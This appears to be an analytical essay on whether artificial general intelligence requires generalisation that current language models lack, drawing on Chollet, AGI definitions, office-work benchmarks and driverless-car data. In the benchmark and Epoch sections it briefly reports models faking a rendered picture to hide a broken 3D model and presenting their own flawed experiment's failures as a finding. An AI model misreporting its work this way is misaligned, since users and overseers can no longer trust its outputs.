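# Whether AGI requires generalisation abilities that current language models lack

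## What the question asks, and what generalisation and AGI mean in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Several companies are trying to build one, mostly by enlarging and further training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about whether this can work. Some hold that language models mostly reuse what was in their training data, and that they lack the ability to handle the unfamiliar, which AGI needs. Others reply that the models already handle enough new situations, or that broad enough training will leave so little unfamiliar that the lack won't matter in practice.

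Much of the disagreement comes from how people use the words "generalisation" and "AGI". "Generalisation" covers everything from doing a familiar kind of sum with new numbers to learning a trade without being taught. Definitions of AGI differ so much that the same system can pass one and fail another.

### How a language model comes to answer a question

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the network predicts the next word in passages from a huge amount of text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure changes the weights slightly to make the right words more probable. Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Developers then usually add reinforcement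 learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. The model tries the problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

A school maths problem shows what the resulting system might be doing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed it in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. It comes from GSM8K, a standard collection on which models already scored about 95%. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are twelve years old, one-third are thirteen and one-tenth are eleven. How many are some other age? The three groups have 6, 10 and 3 members, so the answer is 11.

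A model could arrive at 11 in more than one way. If the training data contained this exact problem, the weights may hold the answer. If the data contained thousands of problems of the same form, the weights may hold the pattern (work out each fraction of the total, add them up, subtract), and the model only has to fill in the numbers. Both are memorisation, which means storing training examples, or solution patterns tied closely to them, and reusing them on similar cases. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The two overlap, because a model that applies the stored pattern to a class of 60 is memorising in this sense and also generalising, though not very far. Saying that a model "generalises" is therefore not very informative without saying how much the new cases differ from those in the training data.

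In an altered version of the problem, one-fifth of the class are twelve, a third *of the rest* are thirteen, and a quarter of those still left are eleven. The stored pattern gives six and a half students, but the correct answer is 12. Someone who works through what the words mean will get it right without having seen a similar problem, and that is general reasoning. If the training data contained no such nested fractions, the problem is also out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data. As Patel remarked, outsiders can seldom tell whether a model trained on much of the internet has seen such problems.

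In-context learning is different again, because the model adapts to the prompt while its weights stay the same. For example, a model might correctly answer the class problem written in an invented number notation, after being given an explanation of the notation and five worked examples in the prompt. Patel's own example was more impressive: Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after its developers put a grammar book and a dictionary in the prompt. People disagree about how far this can replace lasting learning.

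Patel's guest, the AI researcher François Chollet, did not deny that models solve the class problem. He distinguished two things people call reasoning. The first is finding a suitable template in memory and putting in the new values. The second is assembling a new procedure from pieces of old ones when no template fits. He thought language models did the first and that intelligence lies in the second. He also granted that assembling a new procedure takes a lot of stored knowledge, so the dispute was not about whether intelligence needs memory.

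### Chollet's account of skill and of acquiring it

The distinction goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which supplies most of the vocabulary that sceptics of language models now use. Chollet argued that AI researchers had measured the wrong thing by comparing machines with people at particular tasks. A person who plays chess well, for example, must have learned the game, so we can fairly infer that they can learn other things too. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. Developers can raise a system's score as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data, and the higher score doesn't show how the system would cope without them.

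Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio, with the speed of acquiring skills on top and the experience, knowledge and structural head start it took underneath. Chollet's version also gives credit for how hard the generalisation is and specifies the range of tasks. Stripped of its technical apparatus, it looks like this:

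I ≈ average over tasks of (S × D) / (P + E)

Here S is the skill the system reaches on a task, and D is the difficulty of generalising, or how much of what the task demands goes beyond what practice covered. P is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is its relevant experience. Chollet quantifies these with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

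Suppose two programs start with equal knowledge and learn to solve 90% of word problems about fractions, but one needs a hundred practice problems and the other a million. Although they would get the same score on a benchmark, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure because it reached that skill with less practice. This is called sample efficiency, and it is one ingredient of his measure, perhaps the easiest to observe.

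One can object that this is a stipulation. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, but the practical question remains whether a system can do what people want from AGI without learning efficiently, whatever we call that ability.

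Chollet also graded generalisation by how much new situations differ from familiar ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position does not generalise, since nothing in the game is uncertain for it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts similar ones it has not seen. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee, as would a car that can drive itself anywhere or a robot that can make coffee in a strange kitchen. Extreme generalisation means coping with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In the school example, a class of 60 needs local generalisation, while the pupil who later learns to sail or keep accounts shows the extreme kind. Chollet thought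 in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the broad level, but he made that judgement before the models now in dispute existed.

A task can be new to a system but familiar to its developers. If a company's engineers notice their model failing on nested fractions and generate a million practice problems of that type, the next nested-fraction problem will still have numbers the model has not seen. Solving it counts as generalisation in what Chollet calls the system-centric sense, even though the engineers prepared the model for that type of problem. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter and counts only situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Chollet holds people to the same standard, with evolution as the developer, and they meet it because they handle situations that none of their ancestors encountered. The stricter sense is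 hard to test in AI because once a benchmark's task types are public, developers can prepare for them.

### Three definitions of AGI

The meaning of AGI has changed. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how generality has become confused with superhuman ability, although the two are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general but performed rather poorly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived when machines acquired language. Most current definitions are more demanding, but their requirements differ.

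OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the definition into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do the work without someone directing each step.

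When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Business Standard notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, they also include no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. Tech Trenches is a hostile newsletter, and it concedes that even a high GDPval score would not settle the matter, because the test uses single tasks rather than whole jobs held over months. Still, Brockman's remark falls well short of showing that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

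ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles Chollet devised, describes AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is Chollet's idea with the human level as the threshold. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, similarly says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Astra came close to a perfect score on the newest puzzles under one of two test set-ups. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call Astra AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

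The last definition is based on a profile of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a full score means AGI.

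| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Two rows directly concern generalisation. On-the-spot reasoning means solving novel problems that learned habits and schemas alone can't solve, and here the score rose from zero to seven points in two years. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute most of the remaining shortfall to perception. On Raven's matrices, a visual reasoning test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the problems as text rather than images. Long-term memory storage means continual learning,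 the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill during use, and both models scored zero. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thinks that ordinary engineering can probably close every other gap but that this one needs a breakthrough. In October 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that a released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

Hendrycks and colleagues appear not to have scored any model since GPT-5. The website for their definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the GPT-5 profile as its benchmark for frontier models. The 57% score belongs to a model from August 2025, so it does not measure how far current models are from AGI.

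The total is also the weakest part of the scheme. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also warn of "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover for a weakness, for example by putting months of notes into a long prompt because the model cannot store them.

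### Generality as performance on many tasks

Some researchers would drop the search for an underlying ability altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that intelligence tests for AI rest on three assumptions: that a system should do many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent its capability (stability), and that a real property called intelligence explains its success (realism). They want to keep generality only, and define it as expected performance:

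G(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is the range of tasks together with how often each comes up. On this view a model becomes more general simply by doing well on more of Q, and there is no further fact about whether it is "really" intelligent.

They illustrate this with three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports. The second decides that handball and badminton are the tasks that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity captures what the sports demand. The example makes the positions clear, but it is hypothetical and its results are assumed. The evidence from actual models is more modest. Rankings on the ARC-AGI puzzles differ from those on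 LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, so the model that is better at puzzles is not necessarily the one people would rather use.

Dhar and colleagues argue mathematically that testing a model on n independent tasks instead of one cuts the error in estimating its average performance by a factor of about √n. The derivation looks shakier than the result, because an intermediate step contains a term for the number of tasks that does not shrink however many examples each task provides. More important for generalisation, the argument assumes that future tasks come from the same Q as the tested ones, so it gives no assurance about tasks outside Q, which are the ones Chollet cares about. He told Patel that general intelligence is not skill at many tasks added together, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing. Dhar and colleagues can answer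 that an evaluator may add new tasks to Q as they appear. That works for measurement, but it leaves open whether the model can do the new tasks without first being trained on them.

Their proposal is still attractive to a buyer of AI services. If Q is the work a firm needs done next year, average performance on Q is pretty much what the firm wants to know.

### Three claims that people run together

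Arguments about language models and AGI often mix up three separate claims: that current models lack some ability to generalise, that AGI requires this ability, and that AI must be AGI to have a large practical impact. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether current models lack the ability must be tested by experiment, and any answer should specify the date and how far the tasks are from the models' training data. The date matters because GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in the ability profile and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, so a true statement about GPT-4 would have been false about GPT-5. "Lack" could mean that a model can't handle a kind of novelty at all, that it handles it unreliably, or that it needs far more practice than a person would.

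Whether AGI requires the ability to generalise depends on the definition of AGI. Under ARC Prize's wording, it does by definition. A system that needs a million examples where a person needs ten is not AGI, even if it could eventually do every job in the economy, and no experiment could show otherwise. Under OpenAI's wording, the question is empirical. A system with vast stored skill and poor learning could meet the charter's definition if most valuable work consists of tasks close to ones that developers can train on in advance, but not if ordinary jobs keep producing situations that no training set covers. Chollet's remark that the world keeps changing is then a factual premise about work, and its importance depends on how much change there is and how quickly retraining can catch up. The ability profile falls between these two definitions, because a full score requires both on-the-spot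 reasoning and memory storage, but a system could lack both entirely and still reach 80%.

The claim that large practical impact requires AGI is the least secure of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they list several consequential kinds of AI that might come before or after AGI, including systems that can attack critical infrastructure or do all AI research unaided. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argued in early 2026 that no prominent definition had yet been met, but he also allowed that a system could transform society through scientific research while being unable to do most other jobs. Similarly, an AI that outperformed people at a quarter of all economically valuable work would be an enormous change, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming them at most of that work.

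Someone who infers from poor generalisation that AI will have only modest effects needs all three claims, and must use AGI in the same sense in each. ARC Prize's definition makes it true by definition that AGI requires efficient learning, but it also makes it much harder to show that large economic effects require AGI.

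## Whether training on every task in advance can automate office work

A company might try to meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI by training a model on examples of everything office workers do. Whether this would work depends on how much of office work repeats, how far skill at one task carries over to another, and how fast the work changes.

### Patel and Chollet on jobs that stay the same

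In the June 2024 interview, Patel put a version of this plan to Chollet, in which a company records the screen of every remote worker, identifies the skills they use and trains a model on them. All the remote workers lose their jobs, and AI systems generate trillions of dollars of economic activity in their place. Patel asked whether this would still be memorisation. Chollet agreed that it could be, saying that "with memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution". He meant that the tasks, and how often each comes up, must stay the same between when the company collects its data and when it uses the model. When Patel asked whether most jobs are like that, Chollet answered only that there are potentially many things one could automate.

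Chollet called language models a big "interpolative memory". Training fits a very flexible curve to a huge collection of examples, and the model answers a new question by reading off a point between examples it has already seen. A larger model with more data has more facts and solution patterns to draw on, so it is more skilful over a wider range of tasks, but it is no more intelligent in Chollet's sense. He therefore separates automation from intelligence. If engineers can describe a problem and its solution precisely in advance, they can automate it to any level of skill with no intelligence in the system. The system needs intelligence only when it has to deal with change, novelty or uncertainty.

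Chollet appealed to evolution to show that life contains many unpredictable situations. Many insects get by well on behaviour fixed by their genes. If human surroundings had been equally predictable, evolution would have given people the right behaviour at birth, but instead they are born knowing very little and able to learn. This is a good argument about the conditions in which our ancestors lived, but it applies less to an accounts department, where managers have usually taken steps to make the work predictable.

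Patel pressed for a concrete example, asking how soon a boss at Google would notice that a programmer was secretly a language model. "Probably on the first day", said Chollet, because software development means constantly dealing with novelty. He thought programmers were using models as a replacement for Stack Overflow, a website where they look up snippets of code. If models could write software for problems they had never seen, he said, nobody would need software engineers, but he predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

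That picture of programming soon became outdated. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes programmers as delegating code-writing to AI agents and spending more of their time on planning and checking. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as opening files or running programs. Chollet's inference also seems too strong. Engineers decide what to build and whether the result is any good, so a model could solve many unfamiliar programming problems without eliminating their jobs.

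Patel argued that people differ less from the models than Chollet suggested. Children spend years drilling algebra, yet nobody says they have only memorised it. Most adults never invent a theorem, and they spend their working days applying techniques they were taught. Chollet conceded much of this, saying that school is mostly memorisation and that people know what to do in most situations because they have met them before. Unfamiliar situations are then a minority, but a buyer of automation will want to know how often they arise and how much goes wrong if the machine can't handle them.

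Patel and Chollet disagreed partly about what the word "intelligent" means. Patel was interested in what a system can produce, while Chollet was interested in how the system produces it, so both could accept that a heavily trained model might transform the economy without agreeing on whether to call it intelligent. Otherwise they disagreed mostly about how predictable office work is. Someone who thinks office work is largely predictable can accept everything Chollet says about interpolative memory and still expect language models to automate most of that work.

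### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Eighteen months later Patel was making a rather similar argument himself. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, began with what AI companies pay for. A whole supply chain of firms now builds them practice environments for reinforcement learning. One environment might teach a model to navigate a web browser and another to build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. Patel therefore posed a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, all this practice is pointless. If they won't, AGI is not close. (By AGI he meant something economic here, such as a system able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.)

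He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars companies spend on having doctors, PhDs and other experts write questions and model answers for exactly the abilities being tested. Millidge compared this to the old "expert systems", for which companies paid specialists to put their thinking directly into code. The need for so much effort made him expect AGI slightly later.

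AI researcher Andrew Ng describes the same process in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. A laboratory that wants its model to discuss a particular area of healthcare sensibly has to find or generate a lot of text about it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a browser, developers build many "RL gyms", simulated environments where the model practises a narrow set of tasks. A typical person has read and practised far less, yet can generalise to a much wider range of tasks. Ng says that even after training on the whole public web, a model still has trouble adapting to some writing styles that many editors could manage, or using simple websites reliably. He nonetheless thinks piecemeal improvements, together with the limited generalisation that models do have, will keep progress rapid.

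The companies still train models for particular kinds of work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributed the model's performance at professional tasks partly to specialised training for work settings, and mentioned training the model to keep irrelevant context out of the documents it produces.

This spending does not by itself show that the models can't learn on the job, because a company trains a model once and then runs millions of copies. In a made-up example, if an Excel environment costs $1 million and a million people use the resulting model, the training costs a dollar per user. Even if each copy could teach itself Excel in a week, it would be wasteful to make a million copies do so separately. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers, but argues that people underestimate how many of the skills in a job are specific to one company or situation.

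He illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks both were right. One could train that model, but only for the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and the next week she would need another for a different small task. On the invented figures, a single customer would now have to pay the whole $1 million. He says human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job.

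I find this answer persuasive about the macrophages but less so about the laboratories' motives.

Spending on practice environments is decent evidence that current models don't learn office skills well enough by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about how soon they will. A company that expects its models to learn on the job in five years still needs a product to sell this year, and training models in practice environments is a sensible way to get one.

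One reader, replying beneath Patel's essay, goes further and questions whether individual learning matters at all. The reader imagines the AI workforce as a kind of corporation, in which tens of thousands of copies collect experience and others use it to build new practice environments. This collective might learn a job sooner than a person even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The reader admits that this fails where experience can't be multiplied, as in war, because copies can't be sent to fight a thousand different wars to learn how to win one.

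Patel expects diminishing returns from pooled experience. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but he doubts that the millionth would meet anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job. If a thousand consultants meet nearly everything that matters in consulting, their records would make a pretty good training set. Patel could reply that every client has its own files, habits and politics, which other clients' records don't contain. His claim would then be the narrower one that AI consultants need continual learning to acquire this local knowledge.

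### An illustration of coverage

Some invented numbers help to show what training in advance can and can't do. Suppose office work consists of a million types of task, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, a pattern best known from the frequencies of words. The second most common type comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If a company trains its model on the k most common types, the share of actual work they cover is

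coverage(k) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

Training on the 10,000 most common types of task, 1% of the total, covers about 68% of the work. Training on 100,000 covers about 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of types adds about 16 percentage points, so each early environment adds far more coverage than each later one. Covering the last 16% of the work would require training on the remaining 900,000 types.

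Jobs also consist of many steps. Even if a model has trained on every step of a fifty-step job and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

The coverage figures leave out transfer between task types, which is what is in dispute. A model that has practised on 100,000 types of task will have some ability on a new type. The table below gives the chance of completing a fifty-step job at different rates of success on untrained types, assuming 99% success on trained ones.

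| Success on untrained types | 10,000 types trained | 100,000 types trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost never | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 90% | 14% | 29% |
| 99% | about 60% | about 60% |

In this table, the larger training programme is hopeless for whole jobs if there is no transfer, and its extra 90,000 environments add nothing if transfer is perfect. Patel and Chollet, in effect, think that current models transfer too little, while people who expect broad training to be enough think that transfer is improving.

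These figures are not estimates of real work. Nobody has counted the types of task in an office, and it isn't obvious what would count as one type. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can notice and correct a mistake. A human colleague can take over the difficult steps, so 84% coverage is very useful even when the agent has only a tiny chance of finishing a task alone. The figures may also be too optimistic about training in advance, because they assume a fixed list of a million types, whereas Chollet's main worry was that new types keep appearing.

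### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks test models on office work directly. OpenAI's researchers built one of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client from a price list. Experts from the same field compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the usual score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

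The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how they collected finished projects from 358 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace and kept 240 projects, including product animations, architectural drawings and musical arrangements. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as what the freelancer delivered. None of the projects requires physical labour or talking to the client.

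| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240, from real freelance contracts |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in the first results | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Highest later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the first GDPval leader. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* says it was especially strong on document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives later scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

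On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% means that about 38 of the 240 projects were acceptable, up from about 6. But the newer models also worked under better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, each model in the first evaluations had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Models now have up to 24 hours, over thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until the first has improved it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of upgrades, but nobody has measured how much of it is due to the models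 themselves.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on about 85% of GDPval tasks but on about 6% of freelance projects. Slow adoption can't explain the second figure, because the evaluators give the model the whole job with its files and tools. The gap could mean that skill at documents and spreadsheets carries over poorly to animation and architecture. But the freelance projects are also longer and require the model to see well and operate complicated graphical programs, which could also explain the gap. When asked for a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. This might be a failure to generalise or a specific weakness with 3D software.

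Whether a model can complete a project seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length. If the main problem were small errors adding up over many steps, as in the fifty-step calculation, models would do worse on the projects that took freelancers longest. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline, and success rose slightly with human completion time. Models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. Uneven coverage in training would produce this pattern, and so would weakness at processing audio and images. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart without knowing which tasks each model was trained on.

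The high GDPval scores are evidence against the view that models can only do tasks they have practically seen before, unless the training data included very similar tasks, which outsiders can't check. But the scores don't show that a model could do any of the 44 jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with the relevant information in a single prompt, apart from whatever the model has to look up on the web. The instructions don't change partway through, and there are no company policies to remember or confusing half-finished files. GDPval therefore leaves out most of the local knowledge that Patel thinks makes human workers valuable. Brand and Burnham conclude that even with a perfect score, workers would delegate more tasks, but whole professions would not be automated.

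### Local knowledge and transfer

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) is a better test of local knowledge. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to automate their own jobs. They gave six leading models tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

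The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean one. Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (a limit on how much text a model may generate) so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The chart mistake fits Patel's account well, because the models have surely seen a great many charts but did not pick up one organisation's habits from examples. The mistake in the experiment looks more like poor judgement, which more training on experiments might well fix. Epoch is a single small organisation, so these results may not hold for an insurance company.

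Epoch had removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task in their daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen elsewhere as models reach the required standard on more tasks. They suggest that the need to reach that standard is one reason economic effects have lagged behind benchmark scores. If output is 65% right, a person still has to find and fix the other 35%.

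There is also some evidence about transfer across a much wider range of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of more than 6,000 text-based tasks, derived from the US government's list of what people do in their occupations. They found that AI improves mostly in a "rising tide", gradually and across many tasks, rather than in "crashing waves", with abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. One might expect more waves if laboratories improved their models only by adding one skill at a time, so the broad rise suggests that some of what models learn is useful well beyond the tasks they practised, which would move them down the table above. But a laboratory that trains on thousands of tasks at once would also produce a broad rise. The finding also doesn't extend to the animations and floor plans, because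 the tasks were all ones that a language model could attempt in text.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

Patel dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that AI has seen limited use outside programming because firms always take a long time to adopt new technology. He borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, so a system with the same abilities should too. The system should even be easier to employ, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer who had checked one copy would know what the next was like, whereas hiring a person is always risky. If AI had these abilities, Patel argues, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI labour, far more than they were spending.

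The comparison is evidence against the view that existing models are already as capable as human employees, but it doesn't show which ability they lack. A model might fall short because it can't learn a company's habits, because it makes too many mistakes, or because it can't use the software, and only the first is clearly about generalisation. The comparison also doesn't rule out that firms are slow to adopt the weaker systems that exist. A firm that hires an immigrant already knows how to employ people, but to use an unreliable agent it has to reorganise its records and work out who will check the results.

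Patwardhan and colleagues report that models do better on GDPval when they get more context about the task, spend more effort on reasoning, and have better supporting software. A firm could therefore fix at least some failures without waiting for a better model, though fixing them takes time. This fits slow adoption fairly well. The Epoch chart task is evidence against slow adoption, since an organisation began using the model for it once the quality was good enough. But people who study AI for a living are presumably quicker than most to adopt it.

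Data on actual markets are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients were evidently still hiring people, perhaps because the models can't finish the work, because clients haven't yet learned to use them, or because cheaper production makes more ambitious projects worthwhile.

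Programming should be the easiest place to tell these explanations apart, since practice tasks are plentiful and programmers adopt new tools quickly. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Both results make it hard to argue that the models are useless at real programming, or that slow adoption has prevented any effect. The difference between 180% and 30% has several possible explanations. The models may be good at writing code but bad at the less familiar work of turning it into a finished product, which would suggest that they lack generalisation abilities. The extra code could also be waiting for human reviewers in teams that haven't changed how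 they work, which would be slow adoption. Or much of the new code may never have been worth releasing. Counts of code and releases can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require following individual changes and recording where they stopped and why.

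## Driverless cars and robots, and how much practice a machine needs

Companies have trained driverless cars in advance for most of what driving involves, and the cars now carry paying passengers in many American cities. But they needed far more practice than any person gets. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before founding the start-up AMI Labs, thinks this reveals a serious gap. In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. In a reply that NDTV reprinted, LeCun said that cars still lacked level-5 autonomy even though Musk had billions of hours of training data, while "most 17 year olds can learn in 20 hours of practice". He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training.

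The levels come from a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 4 the car does all the driving, and if something goes wrong it must stop safely without relying on a person to take over. It only has to do this in conditions its maker specifies, such as a particular city in reasonable weather. At level 5 it can drive on any road and in any conditions a human driver could manage. Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, runs a level-4 service.

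The operator of level-4 cars chooses which situations they will face. Restricting the cars to one city keeps those situations roughly the same over time, which was Chollet's condition for automating a task by memorisation. Level-5 cars have no such restriction, so they need what Chollet calls broad generalisation.

NDTV also quoted people who disagreed with LeCun, and two of their objections have some merit. One person said the definition of level 5 was irrelevant because superhuman driverless cars are already taking customers. Another pointed out that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training.

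### How well Waymo's cars drive

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by 1 September 2026 Waymo ran a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in May, according to *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* (Hindustan Times). In September it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, though the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

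Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of June 2026. These are the rates of crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
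| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

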